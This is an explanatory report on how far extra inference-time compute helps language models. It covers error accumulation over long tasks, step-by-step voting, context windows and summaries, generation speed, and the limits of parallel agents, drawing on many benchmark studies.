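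The exponential decline that Eliassi-Rad found in R1-Distill models fits q^n and appeared on tasks that involved less searching. When adding up a list of numbers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model performed as if each extra number carried a 3.7% risk of error, and the 70-billion-parameter model performed as if the risk were about 0.3%. Doubling a model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long at the same accuracy.

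Newer models also do worse on longer deductions. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and others on logic problems that required up to ten levels of deduction. Accuracy fell with depth, but the problems also grew, from two facts at the shallowest level to about 95 rules and 268 facts at the deepest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote only slightly more on the hardest problems than on easier ones, and fewer than 20,000 tokens at every level, so they may have stopped too early. Qwen3.5 wrote more as the problems got deeper, without any clear benefit.

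The best-known claim of this kind came from Shojaee and colleagues in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One of their tests was the Towers of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate soon dropped to zero with more. Giving the models the correct algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues saw the drop as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning.

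Most of this collapse could come from a small, constant error rate. A puzzle with D disks needs 2^D − 1 moves, so every extra disk doubles the length of the task. At 99% accuracy per move, the success rate falls like this:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Sinha and colleagues similarly object that the models had the right plan but failed to carry it out, since they followed it for many moves before slipping. Other critics pointed out that the solutions to the largest puzzles were too long for the models to write out, but that doesn't explain failures at eight disks. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning as they approached the size at which they failed, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

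### Thinking longer about the same question

All of these studies made the task longer. Testing whether extra reasoning itself does harm requires keeping the question the same. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions designed to distract the model. In one set, where the answer is always two, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and is finally asked how many fruits it has.

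Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. It fell to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable and improved on some of the questions with code. In another test, where models had to predict students' grades, some relied more on misleading clues when they reasoned longer. Showing them a few worked examples largely corrected this. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high with longer reasoning.

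In some tests, Gema and colleagues asked for more or less reasoning. In others, they let the model answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The second method produced some of the largest drops in accuracy, including one from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek's R1. But a model may keep writing because it has made a mistake, so the error may have caused the extra length. On logic puzzles, longer answers were less accurate for nearly every model, yet several models did better when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

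A simple calculation shows why the same habit can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Suppose each extra stretch of reasoning has a 10% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 2% chance of spoiling a right one. Accuracy then moves toward

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 83%

A model that starts at 50% improves until it levels off at 83%, while one that starts at 98% falls to the same level. The fruit questions are an example of the second case, because the models could answer them immediately. In this calculation, overthinking leads to a plateau rather than a collapse, and the plateau is higher if the model changes fewer of its correct answers.

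Training can improve how well a model uses longer reasoning. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound did much worse with longer reasoning before training, and longer reasoning still gave no clear benefit after ordinary reinforcement learning. After training that also rewarded good reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version also penalised for unnecessary reasoning reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens, so the paper is weak evidence about models that write hundreds of thousands of tokens.

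### More than 2,000 steps in one answer

Sinha and colleagues tried to measure errors in carrying out a plan separately from errors in making one. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Models that didn't reason before answering soon failed. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

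To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. With only correct answers in the record, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Errors in the record led models to make more new errors, and larger models were no less susceptible. This effect would make success fall faster than q^n.

Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. The Qwen3 reasoning models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Their context also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them start afresh. However, the test measured only whether they added the next number correctly, so it doesn't show that they would detect and correct a wrong total.

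Reasoning also let models do much more in a single answer. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and GPT-5 never repaired them, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps.

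These results are evidence against a general limit of 20 or 30 steps. R1's accuracy fell below half at 29 moves on the swapping puzzles of Guo and colleagues, but it could carry out more than 100 additions, so the limit depends heavily on what each step requires. Addition is unusually forgiving because a model can add the numbers in any order and split the list into parts. Sinha and colleagues consider progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

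### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. If the model made one uncorrected error per 1,000 moves, its chance of success would be about 1 in 10^456, so no realistic number of complete attempts would produce a correct solution.

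Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for each move. The model sees only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. MAKER asks for the same move several times until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is correct with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability

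p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle. A lead of three reduces it to one in a billion and raises the chance of success to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so total compute grows slightly faster than the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER made no errors.

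The gain depends on voting after every step. If each call covers several moves, the chance that two answers agree on all of them falls exponentially with the number of moves, so the compute needed rises exponentially. Frequent voting also means the model doesn't have to read a long record of its own work. In tests of single moves, the model's error rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased, which supports the view that the collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking* came mostly from the length of the task.

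Voting works only if repeated attempts at a move don't always make the same error. In two separate runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long. The error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten when an answer exceeded roughly 700 tokens.

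### What other long tasks lack

The prompt included the known solution to the Towers of Hanoi. Most long tasks also require the model to choose a plan, and voting on each step can't fix a bad one. Meyerson and colleagues reported promising early results from agents that also vote on how to divide a task, but they tested the agents on multiplication, where the parts are easy to define.

Each move was also small enough for the model to get right nearly every time. If the model's most likely answer to a step is wrong, voting makes the error more certain. Suppose this happens on one step in 10,000. A 1,000-step project then has about a 10% chance of containing such a step, and more votes from the same model won't help. A different model, a test or a differently worded question might catch the error. In programming and research, a wrong assumption about what the user wants can lead every attempt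 to the same mistake.

Comparing answers was also easy, because correct moves were identical. Two good functions or paragraphs usually differ, so another model would have to judge whether they are equivalent, and it could make errors too.

But much ordinary work doesn't require every step to be right the first time. A programmer can fix a bug an hour after writing it, and an agent can do the same if something alerts it to the problem. METR compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with those of a later model and found that the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while the earlier one tended to repeat failed actions. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback.

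Finally, the position of 20 disks fits in a few lines of text, so each new call could start with everything it needed. An agent several days into a software project also needs to know what it has tried, why it made the choices it did and which parts of the code depend on one another. If that information is missing or wrong, a fresh start can introduce new errors instead of removing old ones.

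## Does the context window limit how long a model can work?

The context window limits how much text a model can use at one time, but a model can keep working long after the record of its work no longer fits in the window. To do so, it has to replace old text with summaries, keep notes in files or hand parts of the work to new copies of itself. Summaries lose information, which does the most harm when earlier findings exist only in the text being replaced.

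### Why long texts cost more

An agent's context window holds its instructions, the task, its earlier reasoning and commands, and the results of those commands. The model relates these pieces of text to one another through a mechanism called attention. In standard attention, it compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs

1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) ≈ n²/2

comparisons. The model also stores two sets of numbers for each token: a key, which it uses in the comparisons, and a value, which holds information that later tokens can draw on. This memory grows in direct proportion to n. The table shows what happens when a run becomes ten times longer, either as one continuous text or as separate segments, ignoring any text carried from one segment to the next.

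| | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens, continuous | 1 million tokens, ten segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention comparisons | 5 billion | 500 billion | 50 billion |
| Most tokens stored at once | 100,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Other computation | 1 unit | 10 units | 10 units |

Attention's compute grows quadratically with the length of the text, but other computation dominates in short texts, so this growth matters only in longer ones. In *The Markovian Thinker*, a small model reasoned in segments of 8,000 tokens. It had to reread part of each segment, so working in segments saved compute only beyond about 32,000 tokens. At 1 million tokens, it cut total compute by a factor of 17.

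Stored keys and values also take up chip memory, which leaves room for fewer users at once. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on three open models by comparing a window of 256,000 tokens with one of 16,000, with request lengths spread evenly up to each limit. With the larger window, each generated token cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

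Developers can reduce the compute attention needs by having some layers look only at nearby text or keep a memory of fixed size. But as long as other layers compare every token with all earlier ones, the compute needed keeps rising with length. Three out of four layers in Qwen 3 Coder Next use such a method, yet its compute needs rose the most.

Retail prices reflect some of this cost. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for input that it has already processed and stored, and $40 per million for output. Above 272,000 input tokens, the stored-input price doubles and the output price rises by half. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens per step therefore pays about $0.08 per step with a stored record of 100,000 tokens and $0.78 with one of 900,000, excluding the charge for storing new text.

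### How much of a million-token window is useful?

GPT-6.2 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of 1 million for the model of that name. Belcak and colleagues estimate that *War and Peace* takes up about 753,000 tokens. Both models can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, so any run of millions of tokens requires many separate calls.

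A model may accept a long input without using all of it well. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5, which accepts 272,000 tokens, on three tasks with inputs of different lengths. GPT-5 remained good at finding a single phrase in a long text. On OOLONG, which requires classifying nearly every entry in a long list and combining the results, its accuracy fell as the input grew, and was 44% at 131,000 tokens. On a version that required comparing pairs of entries, it scored almost zero at 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window.

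Some of this decline occurs because the task itself gets harder, rather than because models have difficulty reading long texts. A list twice as long has twice as many entries to classify and about four times as many pairs to compare. Zhang and colleagues conclude that how much text a model can use effectively depends on the task.

Newer models do better, but their accuracy still falls as inputs get longer. In GraphWalks, the input describes a large network of points and links. When asked to find the points a certain number of links away from a given point, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on inputs in the 256,000-token group and 79.4 in the 1-million-token group, according to Agentpedia's account of Anthropic's system card. The older Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On the simpler task of finding the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 in the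 1-million-token group.

### Working for tens of millions of tokens with summaries

AISI's tests show how a model can use summaries to work far beyond its context window. McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold for summaries at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models, and allowed runs of up to 100 million tokens.

That total includes every rereading of the record, so such runs need fewer summaries than one might expect. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and each summary shrinks the record to 10,000, the model works for 120 steps between summaries. It rereads an average of 70,000 tokens per step, or 8.4 million over the 120 steps. A run of 50 million tokens would need about six summaries and contain about 700,000 tokens of new text.

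That much text would fit in a million-token window, but if the agent never summarised, it would process about 250 million tokens, because its record would average about 350,000 tokens. For ten times as much work, it would process 500 million tokens with summaries and about 25 billion without them. The unsummarised record would also eventually be several times larger than the window.

AISI used the same threshold throughout, so its results don't show how much the summaries hurt performance. Belcak and colleagues tested this directly with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks, including software repairs, command-line tasks and searches of Wikipedia. They compared agents that kept their full history with agents that had to summarise and restart before reaching a limit of between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. The changes in score ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points. Each model lost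 more than 2 points in at most five of the 22 combinations of benchmark and limit. Belcak and colleagues estimate that the shorter contexts would reduce serving costs by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8.

But many of these runs were short. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's median run with full history reached only 18,000 tokens. Its best result with summaries came from a threshold of 36,000 tokens and was 4.4 points higher than its result with full history. Most runs never reached that threshold, so the summaries can hardly explain the gain, and differences of this size may be partly chance.

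In a more demanding version of the experiment, the agent had to rewrite its summary after every action and discard everything else. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2%, compared with 70.0% with full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4%, compared with 84.4%. On command-line tasks, Opus 4.5 gained 4.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.3. The median run's context peaked at 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. These results are good evidence that agents can do ordinary software tasks without a long record, but weaker evidence about projects that take days.

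### What a summary loses

A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what later steps will need. *KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally. If two different histories can produce the same summary, no model can use that summary to answer a question that depends on how the histories differ. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin many times and later must report one particular result. A summary of limited length can't record an unlimited number of tosses, however good the model that writes it.

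In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such losses prevent an agent from finishing. They collected 200 tasks in web search, software repair and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had another model shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the original run had left.

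With summaries from 12 recent models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. It finished 68.5% with the best summaries, which came from Claude Opus 5. Stopping later had opposite effects in search and coding. For coding, Chen and colleagues also tested the agent without a summary, giving it either the files it had already changed or the original ones.

| Point of interruption | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, changed files only | Coding, original files only |
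|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A programming agent saves much of its progress in the code, so it can inspect the files even if the summary is poor. A search agent's evidence is mainly in the record of its search, so the summary has to preserve more the longer the agent has searched. Summaries didn't improve coding performance at the first interruption, but later they added about 14 points, probably because they recorded decisions and failed approaches that weren't in the files.

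Summaries failed in two main ways. When they left out something important, the agent was more likely to repeat work and run out of actions. When they presented a guess as fact, the agent was more likely to stop early with a wrong result. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent can't detect this second kind of error from the summary alone.

The test was much harsher than AISI's setting. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 tokens at the first interruption, so their summaries could be little more than 200 tokens long. The agent also had no spare actions to look anything up again, and that limit alone may have caused some runs to fail. Belcak and colleagues allowed fuller summaries and let agents repeat searches, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

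Researchers are trying to make summaries more reliable. *Beyond Compaction* has the agent label parts of its record as it works, so that a program can later remove whole parts instead of rewriting everything. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) checks whether each entry in a summary came from a tool's output or from earlier saved memory, and deletes reasoning that has no such support. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes summary writing part of reinforcement learning and keeps the most recent steps word for word. According to *RECAP* (2026), training is difficult because the reward covers the whole run, so a good summary followed by an unrelated mistake gets the same low reward as a bad one.

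### Files and fresh copies of the model

An agent doesn't have to rely on its summary if it can look up the original. In the coin example, it could save every toss to a file and read back the one it needs. Belcak and colleagues applied this idea to seven benchmarks with long inputs, some up to a million tokens. They put the documents in files and let the agent search them and read selected passages.

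Opus 4.5 scored from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher than when it received the whole input at once, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher. Some inputs exceeded Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, which probably accounts for part of its largest gains. On the two benchmarks for which Belcak and colleagues plotted document length, most agents read about the same amount however long the documents were, because the answers depended on only a small part of them.

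Reading selected passages isn't enough when nearly every part of the input matters. Zhang and colleagues designed recursive language models for such cases. The system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and at first shows the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code that divides the input and calls fresh copies of a model on the pieces. The code stores the copies' answers as variables too, so the main model never has to hold the whole input in its context window.

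The researchers tested this design with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls, and compared it with other ways of handling long inputs. The search task came with 1,000 documents, totaling 6 million to 11 million tokens.

| Method | Search, 6–11 million tokens | Classifying a list, 131,000 tokens | Comparing pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (input too long) | 44 | 0.1 |
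| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with input in files | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Recursive model, up to three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

Files were enough for the search task, which depends on only a few documents. The task of comparing pairs required many separate model calls, even though GPT-5's context window could hold the whole input eight times over. The test was somewhat unfair to summaries, which were written by the very small GPT-5 nano to save money.

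Dividing the work can also lower accuracy and raise costs. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, accuracy on questions about code fell from 66% without calls to 44% when calls could be nested up to three levels deep. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to programming errors that spread through the calls. Most runs with GPT-5 were cheaper than giving it the whole input, but a few ran into difficulty and went on for so long that the average cost was higher.

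The same design can help with long reasoning. On LongCoT-mini, where each problem consists of linked smaller ones, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 50.6%. But its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26% to 5.6%, and recovered only when the researchers gave hints about how to divide the problems. The hints also raised the overall score to 65.6%. The benefit of delegation therefore depends on how well the model plans the division of the task.

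By late 2026, developers were using delegation on a large scale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in the company's tests the model worked on engineering projects for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A thousand subagents with million-token context windows could hold a billion tokens between them, but each could see only its own million.

### Training a model to think in short segments

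*The Markovian Thinker* goes further than summaries by training the model to need only its most recent text. At the end of each segment, the system deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. The trained model needed as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some problems from the 2025 AIME, nearly six times the limit used in training.

Dividing the reasoning into segments makes training on long attempts much faster. The researchers estimated that training with an average of about 94,000 tokens of reasoning would take 27 months on one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, if the text were continuous, but seven months with segments. If useful budgets depend on the length of training attempts, these savings could help the budgets keep growing.

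Larger models could already work this way to some extent without special training. gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters kept most of their accuracy with segments of 16,000 tokens, though they did worse with 8,000. The method worked less well on crosswords, where the model has to keep track of every word it has filled in. It did about as well as continuous reasoning on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 grids, where there was more to carry forward.

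### A limit or a cost?

Belcak and colleagues argue that long contexts are unnecessary in principle, because the standard theory of computation assumes a machine that sees only a little at a time and keeps its notes elsewhere. They are right about what is possible, but a model may still write poor notes or fail to find the right one when it needs it.

For most long tasks, the context window mainly affects how much processing a task takes, rather than setting a fixed limit on its length. A larger window lets an agent summarise less often but makes it reread more. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from 130,000 to 260,000 tokens would cut the number of summaries from six to three and nearly double the tokens processed.

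Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how much each summary loses. Suppose each summary has a 5% chance of dropping something essential, and the agent can't recover it. A run with six summaries then avoids such a loss 74% of the time, and a run with three avoids it 86% of the time. For a project ten times as long, with 60 or 30 summaries, the chances fall to 5% and 21%, so doubling the threshold no longer helps enough. If the agent could instead recover nine in ten of these losses from files, a run with 60 summaries would avoid a permanent loss 74% of the time. Very long projects therefore depend more on good records than on a larger window.

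## How far do waiting time and the limits of parallel work restrict the gains?

A model writes tokens one after another, so its speed limits how much reasoning a single agent can do in a given time. At the usual speed of a leading model in late 2026, one agent can write about 9 million tokens a day. More agents can do more work in a day, but they shorten a task only where its parts don't depend on one another. In AISI's tests, splitting the same budget among ten attempts helped a lot on written questions and very little on software repairs and mathematics.

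### A billion tokens in 116 days or 27 hours

At 100 tokens per second, a model writes 8.64 million tokens a day and needs about 116 days to write a billion. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a similar speed, 103 tokens per second, for Anthropic's model at its highest effort setting (*Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*).

Some agents have still used a billion tokens in far less than 116 days, because most of those tokens are input that the agent rereads at every step. Reading is much faster than writing because a model can process all the tokens of an input in parallel and reuse stored results for text it has already read. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or just under 1% of the total. At that ratio, a run of a billion tokens includes about 9.6 million written tokens,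 which take 27 hours to generate at 100 tokens per second.

The share of tokens that a model writes rather than reads depends on the task. A model working on a mathematics problem without tools has little to reread. If it wrote half of its billion tokens, the writing would take 58 days.

### What sets the speed

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how fast Nvidia's H100 chips can do this, given that each reads at most 3.3 terabytes per second. Llama 3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes if each of its 70 billion parameters is stored in one byte. One H100 therefore needs at least 21 milliseconds per token, which limits it to 47 tokens per second.

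In those 21 milliseconds, the chip could do the arithmetic for about 300 requests. Providers therefore process many requests together in a batch, so that each read of the parameters serves many customers.

Several chips can share the reading, but they then have to combine their results about four times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the time per token with n chips is

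time per token = (reading time on one chip) / n + c × (√n − 1)

For Llama 3 70B with two bytes per parameter, the reading time is 42.4 milliseconds and c is 0.64 milliseconds.

| Chips | Reading | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, communication adds more time than the extra chips save, so spending more on chips can't increase speed. Actual services usually run slower than the maximum because larger batches make tokens cheaper but give the chips more data to exchange. In a more detailed version of the model, DeepSeek-V3 could reach 215 tokens per second, but the best compromise between speed and price was 116.

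Erdil's rule of thumb is that a model's speed falls with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model four times as large writes half as fast. The rule applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. The number of layers affects speed more than their width does, because the layers have to run one after another.

Long contexts slow generation further. Requests in a batch share the model's parameters, but each has its own stored keys and values, which the chips must read for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, the keys and values for 100,000 tokens take up 36 gigabytes, compared with 244 for the parameters. With seven such requests in a batch, the chips spend more time reading keys and values than parameters. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values to about a sixth of that size per token, but this requires more arithmetic.

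Better chips have raised speed slowly. Erdil estimates that speed at a fixed cost per token rose by about 25% per generation across three generations of Nvidia chips. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about ten generations.

### Paying for faster tokens

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each pass through a large model. A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large one can check them all at once because they are already written. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one and continues from there. The acceptance rule ensures that any text has exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone.

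If the large model accepts each proposed token with probability α, and the small one proposes g tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α^g) / (1 − α)

With α = 80% and four proposals, this is about three. It cannot exceed five, however many tokens the small model proposes, because an early rejection makes the later proposals useless. The small model also takes time to run. Erdil calculates that the method would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a slightly higher cost per token.

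Specialised chips can be faster still. Groq's chips, which keep the model in very fast memory, have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. In 2024 they were only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based services, which fits Erdil's finding that communication is the larger obstacle when texts are short. Cerebras builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, which keeps more of the communication on one chip. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a company announcement, gives a top speed of 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's model on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras advertises its newer CS-4 system as up to 30 times faster than systems built from graphics chips, but both figures are best cases from the seller.

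Customers can also pay for speed without changing models. Fable 5.2's fast mode writes up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price per token, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The next table applies these speeds to one uninterrupted line of work. Its last column assumes the same written share as in Artificial Analysis' tests.

| Tokens per second | Written per day | Time to write a billion | Time for a billion in total |
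|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 million | 116 days | 27 hours |
| 250 | 21.6 million | 46 days | 11 hours |
| 750 | 64.8 million | 15 days | 3.6 hours |

The fastest speed in the table is 7.5 times the slowest, which is less than one order of magnitude.

Models can also do some of the work before a question is asked. In *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026) let models study a document or problem description in advance and prepare notes for likely questions. The models then needed much less compute at question time to reach similar accuracy. The method helped most when the question was easy to predict, and it saved money only when several questions shared the same background. On a set of software tasks, it helped when little compute was available at question time, but ordinary reasoning did better with larger budgets. Preparation therefore shortens the wait more than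 it raises the best achievable score.

### Waiting for tests and experiments

Faster generation doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for something else. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens per step, which takes ten seconds at 100 tokens per second, and then runs tests for five minutes. It completes 279 steps a day. At 750 tokens per second it completes 287, a gain of 3%.

The delays are longer in research. An agent that trains a small model for ten hours to test an idea gets about two results a day, and an agent that depends on a biology laboratory may wait weeks for one. An agent can still use more inference-time compute while it waits. In ten hours, it could write 3.6 million tokens about which experiment to run next. This planning is most valuable when experiments are slow and a bad choice wastes a lot of time. But planning can't replace an experiment whose result nobody can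 predict, and the value of more planning probably falls quickly once the agent has considered the main options.

The agent could also run many experiments at once. The time saved depends on how many it can choose before seeing the results of the others.

### When 5% of the work has to be serial

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the largest possible saving. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n agents divide the rest perfectly, then

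speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If 5% of the work is serial, the task can never run more than 20 times faster.

| Agents | 20% serial | 5% serial | 1% serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 | 4.8 times | 16.8 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 | 5.0 times | 19.6 times | 91 times |
| No limit | 5 times | 20 times | 100 times |

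If 5% of a task must be done serially, going from 100 to 1,000 agents costs ten times as much per hour and makes the task only 17% faster. A model that writes twice as fast would help far more than any number of extra agents.

Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. If a project needs five hours of serial planning and 95 hours of testing ideas, a thousand agents could finish it in 5.1 hours instead of 100. They could also work for the full 100 hours and do 95,000 hours of testing. Inference-time scaling often works in this second way, using the extra compute for a wider search. The law doesn't limit the size of that search, but repeated attempts have diminishing returns.

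### Problems that resist parallel work

Some problems seem to consist almost entirely of serial work. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important machine learning problems are of this kind, and that progress on them therefore requires more serial computation.

Their definition of parallel and serial problems comes from complexity theory. Adding a million numbers one at a time takes about a million steps, but many processors can add pairs of numbers at the same time, then pairs of the sums, and finish in 20 rounds. A problem counts as parallel if it can be solved this way with the number of processors growing no faster than a power of the problem's size, and the number of rounds no faster than a power of the size's logarithm. All other problems are inherently serial.

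One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. In every round, eight simple rules set each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Nobody knows a general way to predict a distant round without working through most of the rounds before it. The same is true of predicting the positions of many colliding balls, because each collision affects later ones.

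Parallel work can replace serial steps in such problems, but the amount of work grows exponentially with the number of steps. Processors could test every possible sequence of intermediate states in parallel, checking all the steps in each sequence at once. If each step has two possible outcomes, there are about a million sequences to test for 20 steps and about a trillion for 40.

This helps explain why written reasoning is useful. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token, which limits the number of successive operations in one pass, however wide the layers are. Each written token adds another pass that can build on the earlier ones. Diffusion models, which refine a whole output over many rounds, may not offer a faster alternative. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these models can't solve inherently serial problems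 even with unlimited rounds of refinement. The proof assumes a fixed-size output and a well-trained model, so it does not cover every way of generating text by diffusion.

The theory is a weaker guide to everyday tasks. It relies on the widely held but unproved assumption that some problems computers can solve in reasonable time are hard to split into parallel work. It also concerns the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. They classify mathematical questions as inherently serial because a solution can be a network of arithmetic steps that depend on one another. But a school problem has only a few such steps, and a long proof may contain many lemmas that different agents could prove separately.

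For evidence, they cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks and the GPQA Diamond science questions, in which longer reasoning beat voting among several answers with the same number of tokens. This shows that voting is a weak way to use parallel compute. Voting can only select an answer that the model already gives often, so the result doesn't show that the questions require serial work.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

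McFadyen and colleagues compared serial and parallel work more directly by giving the same total token limit either to one attempt or split equally among ten. The ten attempts counted as a success if any of them was correct, so the results assume that someone can recognise the right answer. On HealthBench, a success meant scoring above the median.

| Benchmark | Total limit (tokens) | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten attempts do better from |
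|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Parallel attempts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. In the other three, the model works in an environment that keeps its files and the effects of its commands. Each new attempt has to repeat the groundwork, such as finding the relevant code, and a short attempt may run out of tokens before it gets further. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did worse than one until each had more than 2 million tokens.

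The large gains partly result from AISI's rule of ending an attempt once the model kept repeating its answer. On HealthBench, a single attempt therefore left most of its 10 million tokens unused, while ten attempts let the model start afresh each time and used more tokens in total. The comparison is fairer on TerminalBench, where many unsuccessful attempts used their full budget.

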